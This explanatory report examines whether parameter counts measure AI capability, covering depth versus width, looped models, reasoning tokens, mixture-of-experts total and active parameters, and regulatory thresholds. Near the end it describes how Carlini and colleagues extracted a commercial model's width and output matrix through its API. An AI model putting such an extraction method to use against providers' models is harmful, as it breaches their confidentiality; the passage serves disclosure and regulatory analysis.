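Work is serial when each step has to wait for an earlier result. A treasure hunt is serial because each clue gives the location of the next, so nine extra people hardly speed it up. Counting ballots is not serial, so ten people can do it in about a tenth of the time that one person needs. A transformer's layers run one after another, so adding layers lets it take more steps in sequence, while making them wider only lets it do more work at the same time.

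Some problems that look completely serial can be solved in fewer steps by working in parallel. Suppose each of 100 numbered boxes contains a card with the number of another box, and the task is to start at one box and follow the cards 16 times. One person opening boxes needs 16 steps, but a team with a helper at every box needs only four rounds. In each round, all the helpers read the card in the box that their own card points to, and then copy that number onto their own card. After one round, every card points two boxes ahead along its chain, after two rounds four, after three rounds eight, and after four rounds 16. The rounds still have to happen one after another, but their number is the base-2 logarithm of the chain's length, so a chain of 1,000 links takes only about ten.

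Attention suits this shortcut because every token can look up information from an earlier one. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a transformer can follow a chain of *k* links with log₂(*k*) + 2 layers, rounding the logarithm down. Six layers are enough for 16 links, and the model doesn't have to get wider as the chain gets longer.

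In Sanford and colleagues' version of the task, the chain runs through a string of letters. To follow a link, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", the final "a" leads to the "b" after the previous "a", and that "b" leads to the "c" after the previous "b". They trained small transformers on strings of 100 letters to see whether the models would learn the shortcut. Models with four layers could follow chains of up to four links, models with five layers up to eight, and models with six layers up to 16. Each extra layer doubled the length of chain a model could follow, as the formula predicts.

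### Why width can be a costly substitute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, compared depth and width directly. One of their tasks is to read a list of shuffles of five objects and report the order of the objects after each shuffle. A model can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which again takes a logarithmic number of rounds. They proved that 4 × log₂(*n*) + 5 layers are enough for *n* shuffles, rounding the logarithm up. By this formula, a model with 32 layers could handle 64 shuffles, and one with 80 layers could handle about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it skips the rounding.)

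Extra width doesn't seem to help nearly as much. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, even if its width grows as a power of the input's length. These are the problems that a certain type of circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. Each component of the circuit can do little more than check whether enough of its inputs are switched on, though a longer input may require more components.

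Complexity theorists generally believe that no such circuit can track the shuffles, or determine whether a path connects two points in a network, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, a model of fixed depth would need its width to grow faster than any power of the input's length to solve these problems. Otherwise, a wide, shallow model might solve them without its width growing that fast. The proof that logarithmic depth is enough doesn't depend on the conjecture.

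Sanford and colleagues also argue that a narrow model can't do much better than logarithmic depth, but they rely on a different unproven conjecture. It concerns computers with limited memory that exchange messages in rounds to tell one large ring of points from two rings half its size. The conjecture is that the number of rounds they need grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the large ring's size.

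The shuffling experiments fit the theory well. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512, and models with 6 layers at widths of 128 to 1,024. They recorded how many shuffles each model could track with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling the number of shuffles required about 4.8 more layers, whereas doubling the width added only about seven shuffles.

These results imply that a shallower model would need vastly more parameters to do the same task. To track 100 shuffles, a model of width 512 would need about 16 layers, or about 50 million parameters by the usual formula. A six-layer model would need a width of about 840,000, or about 50 trillion parameters. The exact figure means little because it extrapolates far beyond the maximum width of 1,024. The task is also especially hard for shallow models.

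On other problems, width can substitute for depth. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs, which are networks of points and links. The model receives one token per point, listing that point's links. If the width grows in proportion to the number of points, two layers are enough to tell one ring from two, because a single token can then hold the whole graph. This is consistent with the conjecture about rings, which applies only when each computer's memory is too small to hold the whole graph.

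Yehudai and colleagues also found tasks where depth is a poor substitute for width. One is detecting two points that link to each other. If the number of attention heads and the numerical precision stay the same, the product of width and depth has to grow at least in proportion to the number of points, so a narrow model would need far more than logarithmic depth. But keeping depth fixed can require a very wide model. If the conjecture about rings is true, a fixed-depth model's width would have to grow almost with the square of the number of points to check whether a set of path fragments forms a loop that uses every link exactly once.

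They then trained models with about 100,000 parameters each, ranging from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40. The models had to determine whether a graph was connected, or count its triangles or four-sided loops. Graphs in the main comparison had up to 100 points. All the models did about equally well, but the wide, shallow ones trained and ran much faster.

The proofs assume that a feed-forward step can compute any function of a token's list, so one layer can do a lot of serial work that is not counted as extra steps. The experiments don't rely on this assumption, but they cover only small graphs and three tasks. Together with the shuffling results, they show that parameters and steps don't trade off at a fixed rate. A regulator couldn't, for example, expect to get a better measure of capability by multiplying a model's parameter count by its depth.

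### Running the same layers again

A looped model sends each token through some of its layers several times before predicting the next token. These layers use the same parameters on every pass, so the parameter count includes them only once.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. Two layers read the input, four run in a loop and two produce the output. With 32 loops, each token passes through 132 layers (2 + 4 × 32 + 2). The looped layers have about 1.5 billion parameters, so running them 32 times takes as much computation as using about 48 billion parameters once. The rest of the model brings the total to about 50 billion.

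During training, the researchers varied the number of loops at random around an average of about 32, so that users could choose the number after training. With a single loop, the finished model solved none of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. With 32 loops, it solved 35% to 42%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the format of the answers.

The score of zero exaggerates the benefit of looping, because a model trained to loop about 32 times will do badly if it stops after one. A fairer comparison is with a matching model that Geiping and colleagues trained without loops on the same data. After 180 billion training tokens, the looped model solved 10.2% of the maths problems and the non-looped model 2.2%, under the more lenient marking. The gap was proportionally smaller on SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly test recall, where the looped model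 scored 80.6% and the non-looped model 73.2%. Even this comparison favours looping, because the looped model used far more computation during training.

The 50-billion-parameter figure describes how much computation the model needs to run, not how good it is. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, solved more than 60% of the same maths problems with about a seventh of the computation per token. It had trained on five times as much text, which puts looping at a disadvantage in this comparison, but the result shows that adding steps doesn't automatically make a small model as good as a large one.

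The strongest results so far for looped language models are in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its two Ouro models have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, mostly with four loops. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at different numbers of loops. AIME is a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and the "Thinking" versions were trained further to write out their reasoning.

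| Model | Test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 64.5 |
| Ouro 2.6B | MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | AIME 2025 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 38.0 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 24.3 |

The second loop helps most, and scores fall once the model loops more often than it did in training. By eight loops, the larger Thinking model has lost half its AIME score. The single-loop scores are again artificially low. Alibaba's Qwen3, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters, scores 62.5 on MMLU, so looping probably gives the smaller Ouro model an advantage of about five points for its size, rather than the 26 one might infer from the table.

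Zhu and colleagues conclude that the Ouro models match ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on most tests, which would mean that looping makes each parameter two to three times as effective. In their abstract, they claim the models match ones with up to 12 billion. The smaller Ouro model scored 82.4 on one set of maths problems, compared with 59.6 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, but it scored lower on MMLU, with 67.4 against Qwen3's 73.2.

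The comparison is hard to interpret because the models were trained on different data. Qwen3 was trained on almost five times as much text as Ouro, but the final stage of Ouro's training relied heavily on maths, code and worked answers to questions. This probably raised Ouro's scores, as instruction data did in Bilibili's experiment.

Running four loops takes nearly four times as much computation per token as running one. The smaller Ouro model therefore uses about as much computation as an ordinary model with 5 billion parameters, and the larger one about as much as a model with 10 billion. Looping has saved memory, but both models use slightly more computation than the ordinary models they match.

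A small controlled experiment gives cleaner evidence that repeated steps can replace parameters. Zhu and colleagues trained models to find the remainder when the result of nested sums and products is divided by 23, without writing down intermediate results. On expressions with up to 24 operations, a three-layer model got 11% right. Running its three layers four times raised that to 92%. A model with 12 different layers got only 35%, although it did as much computation as the looped model and had four times as many parameters in its layers. Perhaps a looped model can learn a rule once and reuse it, while an ordinary model has to learn the same rule separately in several layers. But the 12-layer model might have caught up with more training.

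*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, published in August 2026, evaluates the Ouro models alongside "retrofitted recurrent models", which suggests that developers can add loops to existing models instead of having to build them in from the start.

### A puzzle-solver with 7 million parameters

The most extreme case is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung introduced in *Less is More* (2025). It has two layers and 7 million parameters, fewer than GPT-3 Small has in its embeddings alone. It solves puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs, then applies it to a new grid.

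According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition built around these puzzles, the model starts with a draft answer and improves it in up to 16 steps. In each step, it repeatedly updates lists of numbers that serve as working notes, then uses them to revise the answer. The model scored 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the harder second version. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that this beat most large language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters.

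The model can't do other tasks, though, such as holding a conversation or writing a program. It learned from scratch on puzzles like those in the test, as *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) explains. Like the image-segmentation model that Gupta and colleagues use as an example, it shows that a small specialized model can outperform a large general-purpose one at one task. Its size is also debatable, because the count of 7 million parameters excludes the embeddings that identify individual puzzles.

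The score is also in some doubt. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes about 11 percentage points of the model's accuracy to a vote among 1,000 attempts at each puzzle. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a similar design with 27 million parameters, was reported to score 41% on public puzzles. It scored 32% when the benchmark's organisers tested it on unpublished puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The organisers expected some drop, but this one was on the high side of normal variation.

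### Writing, tools and repeated attempts

A language model can also take more steps by writing out its reasoning. Every token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can use the result of one step in the next. A model with 32 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before answering has run those layers 1,000 times in sequence.

Extra computation steps add to inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer. A dense model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters that processes 10,000 tokens uses about as much compute as one with 70 billion that processes 1,000, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A developer with a fixed compute budget can choose between a large model that answers briefly and a small one that reasons at length.

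Snell, Lee, Xu and Kumar argued in the title of a 2024 paper that using more computation at inference "can be more effective than scaling model parameters". Whether it is depends on the problem, because written steps suit some problems better than others. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least *k* written tokens to follow a chain of *k* links, unless it is extremely wide. A chain of 16 links would therefore take at least 16 written tokens, whereas a six-layer transformer can follow it without writing any. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a logarithmic number of written steps doesn't take a transformer beyond TC⁰. Writing is therefore a slower way to add serial steps than depth, but it works with a finished model and can continue for thousands of tokens.

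By late 2025, test results often specified how much reasoning a model could do. ARC Prize listed the best commercial model on the second version of its puzzles as "Opus 4.5 (Thinking, 64k)", which means Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with up to 64,000 tokens for reasoning. It scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, far above the Tiny Recursive Model's 8%. But a result at one token limit doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. Ouro's scores at different numbers of loops are better evidence of this because only the number of steps changes.

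A simpler way to use more computation is to let a model attempt each problem repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues tested several models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by distillation averaged 30% on a single attempt, but solved 67% of the problems at least once in ten attempts. Its 7-billion-parameter counterpart averaged 57% on a single attempt. With ten attempts, the smaller model could therefore beat the larger one's single-attempt score, provided that someone could pick out the right answers.

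When a model makes repeated attempts at a problem in mathematics or medicine, it is often hard to tell which answer is right, because a wrong one can look convincing. Success is easier to recognize in hacking, because an attacker can see whether a program has broken into a computer. Repeated attempts may therefore add more to some dangerous capabilities than to ordinary usefulness.

Tools move some of the serial work outside the model. A model that can run code doesn't need enough layers to follow a million links, because it can write a short program that follows them. The computer carries out the million steps, so neither the parameter count nor the model's own inference compute reflects them.

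### What extra steps don't provide

Zhu and colleagues tested whether looping lets a model store more knowledge. They repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies on models with 1 million to 40 million parameters, comparing one loop with four. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter in both cases. This fits Ouro's results. The smaller Ouro model did better than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on maths problems but worse on MMLU, which tests a lot of factual knowledge.

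Geiping and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested their model on elementary science questions with and without a relevant fact in the prompt. Adding the fact raised its score from 38.2% to 49.2% and OLMo 2's from 46.2% to 53.4%. They describe this as almost closing the gap, but the gap shrank only by about half, from 8 points to 4.2. They take the result as a sign that their model reasons well but has memorised less. That is plausible, but an ordinary model, Pythia with 12 billion parameters, gained even more from the added fact, so the test doesn't show that looping is the reason for the gain.

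More steps aren't enough for every reasoning problem either. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, some problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, probably need far more than a logarithmic number of steps. On easy questions, there is little left to gain after the first few steps. When Zhu and colleagues let the smaller Ouro model set its own number of loops, it averaged 2.5 and scored about 66% on MMLU, barely below its score with four.

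### One count, a range of capabilities

A parameter threshold would treat Geiping's model as the same 3.5-billion-parameter model whether it loops once and fails every maths problem or loops 32 times and solves more than a third of them. The Ouro models have a setting that controls how readily they stop looping, which users can change without further training.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can limit the number of loops, the length of the reasoning and the number of attempts. Once people can download the weights, they can choose these settings themselves and add tools that didn't exist when the developer released the model. These changes wouldn't affect a legal duty that depends on the model's size.

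A rule could still use the parameter count to estimate how much a model has memorised, since looping doesn't affect storage. A regulator would have to test the model to find out what it can do, and the result would depend on the settings. A developer that tested only short answers could report a low score for a model that is dangerous when it reasons for an hour. The test would have to allow at least as much computation as a determined user could use. For looped models, the highest setting may not show the model's full ability, because both Ouro models did worse with eight loops than with four.

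## Which parameters count when only part of the model runs?

A looped model uses the same parameters several times for each token, whereas a mixture of experts stores a large number of parameters and uses only a small share of them for each token. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those that process a given token. The total better indicates how many facts the model can hold and what hardware it needs, while the active count determines how much computation each token takes. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, so using the wrong count can put it on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

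### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

In an ordinary transformer layer, every token goes through the same feed-forward step. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller feed-forward blocks instead, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. DeepSeek (2024) sets out the procedure in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3:

1. The router compares the token's list of numbers with a list it keeps for each expert, and gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
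2. It selects the experts with the highest scores, and only these process the token.
3. It divides each selected expert's score by the sum of the selected scores, which gives weights that add up to 1.
4. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its weight, adds up the results and adds the sum to the token's original list.

Suppose four experts score 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the router selects the two with the highest scores. The first and third process the token, and their outputs are weighted 0.6 and 0.4. The other two experts' parameters add no computation for this token. DeepSeek-V3 also has a shared expert in each of these layers, which processes every token.

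Despite the name, nobody assigns the experts subjects. The router chooses afresh for every token in every layer, though some of DeepSeek's experts turned out to be used more for certain kinds of text. Training can go wrong if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the others learn little, yet they still count fully towards the parameter total. To prevent this imbalance, DeepSeek adds a bias to each expert's score when the router makes its selection. After each training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

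DeepSeek-V3's total and active parameter counts follow from its dimensions, which *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists layer by layer. Each expert has three matrices with 7,168 × 2,048 entries, or 44 million parameters. A layer has 256 experts that the router chooses from and one shared expert. Together they have 11.3 billion parameters, while the layer's attention step has only 0.19 billion. With 58 such layers, three ordinary layers and two embedding matrices, the total is 671 billion. For each token, the router selects eight of a layer's 256 experts. These eight and the shared expert have 0.4 billion parameters, less than 4% of the layer's expert parameters. Adding up all the parts that each token uses gives about 37 billion, the active count that DeepSeek reports.

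The active count applies to one token, and different tokens use different experts. If the router chose at random, a paragraph of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in each layer. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* describes 52 billion of that model's parameters as active for each answer, but an answer of more than a few tokens would use far more than that.

### Two sizes for every model

Mixtures of experts have become the usual design for large models. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 as examples. Developers of downloadable models often publish both total and active parameter counts, as the French company Mistral AI does for Mistral Large 3 in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). The table gives both counts for five models from DeepSeek and Mistral.

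| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 5.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 1 trillion | 49 or 52 billion | About 5% |

Reports differ on how many active parameters Mistral Large 4 has. Gerke's *Large 4* gives 49 billion for the October 2026 preview. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* gives 52 billion, citing the model card released with the weights later that month. Mistral trained the model further between the two releases, but training doesn't change the number of parameters. The difference may come from what Mistral included in the count.

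Press coverage often gives only the total parameter count. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Alibaba have all released models with over a trillion parameters, and calls parameters a primary measure of capability. Without the active parameter counts, readers can't tell how much computation these models do. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token does about a twentieth of the computation per token of a dense model of the same size.

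The choice of count can also decide whether a law applies. Mistral AI lists Mistral Small 4 at 119 billion total parameters, above the 10-billion minimum in Vermont's H.341, but the model's 6 billion active parameters are below it.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the EU's compute threshold

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Whether the model falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk, which begins at 10²⁵ FLOP, depends on which count goes into the usual formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens:

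- with active parameters, 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold;
- with total parameters, 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

The lower figure is right because the formula counts operations in the forward and backward passes, and an expert performs none of these for a token unless the router selects it. On average, each of the 256 experts processes one token in 32, or about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) also use active parameters in the formula and consider the result a good estimate for mixtures of experts.

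DeepSeek's hardware records confirm that the higher figure is impossible. This stage of training took 2.664 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed as the H100 at 16-bit precision, about 989 trillion FLOP per second. Running at that speed throughout, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek did much of the work at 8-bit precision, which doubles the peak speed, but even doing all of it that way would have allowed only 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the figure based on total parameters. The figure based on active parameters would need only 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak, which is plausible for a large training run.

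A provider who reads the rules carelessly could still make the mistake. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the parameter figure in the formula as the total. But they offer the formula only for "some dense" large language models, where the total and active counts are the same. For neural networks in general, they calculate compute as the number of training passes times the number of operations per pass, which for a mixture of experts depends on the active count. A provider may also estimate compute from chip hours, as in the check above.

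### What the two counts predict

Both counts are needed to predict how well a sparse model performs. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models at DeepMind, using three routing methods and up to 512 experts per layer. They found that they could predict a model's loss from its total parameters and its computation per token, and that increasing either lowered the loss.

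They then combined the two into an effective parameter count, the size of a dense model that would have the same loss. For example, a model might have a billion active parameters and 64 experts in every second layer, with each token using one of the 64. Its total is about 22 billion parameters. The published formula for the best routing method gives an effective count of about 3 billion, much closer to the active count than to the total.

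The advantage shrinks as models grow. With the same 64 experts, the effective count is about 4.5 times the active count at 100 million active parameters, but only about twice the active count at 10 billion. By extrapolation, the advantage disappears at 937 billion for the best routing method and at about 85 billion for the other two.

An effective count would be convenient for a regulator because it puts dense and sparse models on one scale. But Clark and colleagues warn that their numbers hold only for models trained on 130 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 was trained on more than 100 times as many. The effective count also depends on the routing method, so it can differ between two models with the same total and active counts. It is also based on loss, and sparse and dense models with the same loss don't always do equally well on tasks.

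#### The best degree of sparsity

Abnar and colleagues at Apple define sparsity as the share of experts that a token doesn't use, which is 97% for DeepSeek-V3, not counting its shared expert. They trained models of different sizes and sparsities and found that sparser models reached a lower loss at equal training compute. As sparsity rose, the best total parameter count went up and the best active parameter count went down. This makes sense because a model with fewer active parameters can train on more tokens for the same compute, and its extra experts give it more room to store what it learns.

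*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) repeats this finding at five compute budgets, using a different definition of sparsity. If developers follow this advice, the gap between their models' total and active parameter counts will keep growing. Over time, a threshold on total parameters would then cover more models and a threshold on active parameters would cover fewer, even if every developer used the same amount of compute.

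When memory restricts a model's total size, sparsity helps only up to a point. For a fixed total parameter count and compute budget, Abnar and colleagues found an optimal sparsity, which was higher for larger models and approached 100% for the largest. A small model with extreme sparsity has too few active parameters to do much with each token.

Abnar and colleagues also compared models with equal loss. Sparsity made no difference to scores on tests of language understanding, commonsense reasoning and world knowledge, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. The researchers suggest that sparser models do worse on tasks requiring more reasoning because they use less computation per token, but they call for further analysis. This explanation doesn't fit the commonsense reasoning results very well.

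#### Experts and memory

Later experiments give better evidence that extra experts help memory more than reasoning. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained dense and sparse models on 65 billion tokens. On questions about world knowledge, the sparse models roughly matched dense models with the same total parameter count, although they used far fewer parameters per token. They did worse than those dense models on commonsense and mathematics tests.

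Jelassi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on models with a single layer. Memorising arbitrary facts divides easily among experts, because the router can send each input to the expert that stores its answer. To memorise labels for a million random sequences at a width of 100, a dense model needs on the order of a million parameters. A sparse model with 100 experts also needs about a million in total, but only about 20,000 of them have to be active. (These figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors.)

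Reasoning about a network of points is harder to divide among experts. To find out whether two points share a neighbour, the attention step has to bring information about both into one token's list of numbers before the experts run. If the list is too short to hold the information, no number of experts can recover it. A dense model avoids the problem by using its parameters for width. With the same total, a model with 64 experts would have only about an eighth of that width. The proof doesn't cover models with many layers, but small experiments on finding shortest paths agreed with it. Accuracy rose with the width of dense models and hardly changed with more experts.

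Nakamura and colleagues found that extra experts can make a model worse at mathematics. They trained 16-layer models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, training loss fell and scores on trivia and commonsense questions rose, but scores on grade-school maths problems rose and then fell. Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for their 125 billion tokens. Among models with the same training loss, those with more active parameters also did better at maths.

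A model with more total parameters can therefore reason worse, at least when the amount of training text is fixed. Neither reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers) nor extra computation at inference removed the pattern. Abnar and colleagues found that writing out intermediate steps helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters. Both results can be true, because a sparse model can gain a lot from the extra steps and still do worse than a less sparse one that takes the same steps.

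These experiments used models much smaller than those that most worry regulators. DeepSeek's tests of large models are less controlled, but they suggest the same link between total parameters and memory. The table gives scores for four models before their final training as chatbots. TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions test factual recall, and MATH consists of competition math problems.

| Model | Total | Active | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions | MATH |
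|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B (dense) | 72 billion | 72 billion | 71.9 | 33.2 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 80.0 | 38.6 | 43.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 82.7 | 41.5 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 82.9 | 40.0 | 61.6 |

DeepSeek-V2 uses less than a third as many parameters per token as Qwen2.5 72B. It recalls more facts but does worse at mathematics. Across the four models, factual recall rises almost in step with the total parameter count. Mathematics scores follow neither the total nor the active count. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has the highest score and the second-lowest active count. The models come from three developers that used different training data, which probably explains much of the difference in mathematics.

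### Should a register record active parameters?

McKernon and colleagues propose that their register of advanced models record both the total and the average number of active parameters. They argue that smaller dense models can outperform sparse ones with many more parameters, so the active count may be a better measure of capability and therefore of risk. They admit that researchers haven't studied this measure much. They also mention DeepMind's effective parameter count, but note that few people have adopted it and nobody has verified it independently.

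McKernon and colleagues want developers to average the active count over a wide range of inputs. This is unnecessary for DeepSeek-V3 because every token uses the same number of experts. The average matters when the router can select more experts for some tokens than for others, and it would then depend on the choice of inputs. McKernon and colleagues' 10% tolerance applies only to the total count, although the active count is harder to determine.

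Recording both the total and active parameter counts is sensible and takes developers almost no effort, but replacing the total with the active count would be a mistake. For example, Mistral Small 4 has fewer active parameters than the dense 8-billion-parameter model in the Mistral 3 series, but it stores about 15 times as many parameters and can probably recall far more facts.

The total parameter count also determines the hardware needed to run a model. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1,340 gigabytes, while its active parameters would take up 74. Lautier reports that the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 is about 610 gigabytes and needs four data-centre chips. The active parameters would fit in about 26 gigabytes at that precision, little enough for a good laptop. A user could keep most of the experts in slower, cheaper memory and load them when needed, but the model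 would be slow because almost every expert is used within a paragraph or so.

A regulator who wants to know how many people could run a leaked or downloadable model should look at its total parameter count and numerical precision. Estimating the compute needed for training or for each token requires the active parameter count. For reasoning ability, the evidence supports using both counts and the amount of training data, but only as a rough guide.

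### Harder cases

Some parameters are hard to classify as active or inactive. The simplest example is the embedding matrix at the start of a model. DeepSeek-V3's has 927 million parameters, but the model looks up only one row of 7,168 numbers for each token. Counting the whole matrix as active gives about 37.6 billion active parameters, and leaving it out gives 36.6 billion. DeepSeek's figure of 37 billion fits the second method better. The separate output matrix is the same size, but the model uses all of it for every token.

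A developer can use the same kind of lookup to build a much larger memory. A table with one row of 7,168 numbers for each of ten million common phrases would add 72 billion parameters to a model's total. Looking up one phrase would add only 7,168 to the active count and almost nothing to the computation. If training sets the numbers in the table, they are parameters by the ordinary definition, and a count of total parameters should include them. If the table contains documents that the model searches, it is closer to a database. Either kind of table can supply facts that the rest of the model lacks.

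Developers also leave some parts out of the published size because the model doesn't use them to answer. DeepSeek trained an extra module to predict one more token ahead because this improved the main model's results. The main model can run without the module, and the 671 billion parameters don't include it. If it is about the size of one of the model's other layers, it would add about 11.5 billion parameters, more than many smaller models have in total.

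Product names can be misleading too. Google's Gemma 3n models are labeled E2B and E4B, where E stands for "effective". They store about 5 billion and 8 billion parameters, but they can keep part of their embeddings outside the main processor's fast memory, so they need about as much of that memory as ordinary models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. This "effective" size describes memory use, whereas Clark's effective parameter count is based on loss and the effective size in the densing law is based on test scores. A law that referred to "effective parameters" would need to define the term.

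A single product can also contain several models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025 as a system that sent some questions to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. Such a system resembles a mixture of experts, except that each model can work alone. If a company served ten models with 8 billion parameters each under one name, a regulator could count 8 billion or 80 billion. Counting the models separately makes sense if each question goes to only one of them, but the sum describes the system better if several models work on the same question and combine their answers.

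A developer can merge two models with the same design by averaging their parameters, which produces one model of the original size. Its parameter count doesn't show that two training runs went into it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, its training compute includes the compute used to train the weights that were merged.

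## Can a regulator check a parameter count, and can a developer stay under it?

A regulator with access to a model's weights can count its parameters exactly. Without that access, it has to rely on the developer's own figure or on outside estimates, which are often wrong by a factor of two or more. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, can demand the figure. A developer could probably keep a model just below a size limit with little loss of capability. But developers also have commercial reasons to keep models small, so it would be hard to tell whether the limit had influenced them.

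### Open weights and closed models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters. The files list the dimensions of every matrix, so a short program can calculate the total. File size gives a quick check, since a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. People can then disagree only about definitions, such as whether to include embeddings.

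Most leading closed models have no published size. OpenAI gave GPT-3's full dimensions in 2020 but left GPT-4's size out of its 2023 technical report, and Google also withheld PaLM 2's size. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) mentions two common explanations for this secrecy, competition and safety. Nikolić suggests a third, that secrecy stops outsiders from working out what a model costs to run.

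Researchers have published estimates for many closed models, but these are unconfirmed and can differ widely. In 2026, Nikolić estimated that one of OpenAI's "mini" models had at least 12 billion parameters. He reports that Li, in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put the same model at 137 billion. Both could be right, because 12 billion is a minimum and Nikolić's method can greatly understate the size of a mixture of experts. Li acknowledges that estimates for individual models also change with the scoring rule. According to Nikolić, Li deducted marks for wrong answers, but the current version of Li's preprint doesn't.

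### Estimating size from outside

Carlini and colleagues were the first to extract precise information about the inside of a commercial language model through its API, the interface that customers' programs use to send prompts and receive answers. They recovered the model's width, which is the length of the final list of numbers it uses to score every token in its vocabulary. Because all the scores come from that list, they can vary in only as many independent ways as the list has numbers. The researchers collected scores for many prompts and found the width from the point at which further prompts added no new independent variation.

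On five of six open models, the method gave the correct width or missed by one. For less than $20, it recovered the widths of two older OpenAI models (1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage) and the whole matrix that converts the final list into token scores. It also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200.

Width alone doesn't determine the parameter count, though. By the usual formula, a model of width 2,048 has about 0.6 billion parameters in its layers if there are 12 of them, and 2.4 billion if there are 48. A regulator who knew only the width couldn't tell whether the model had reached a billion parameters. OpenAI and Google have also restricted their APIs since Carlini and colleagues told them about the method, so the method is now harder or more expensive to repeat.

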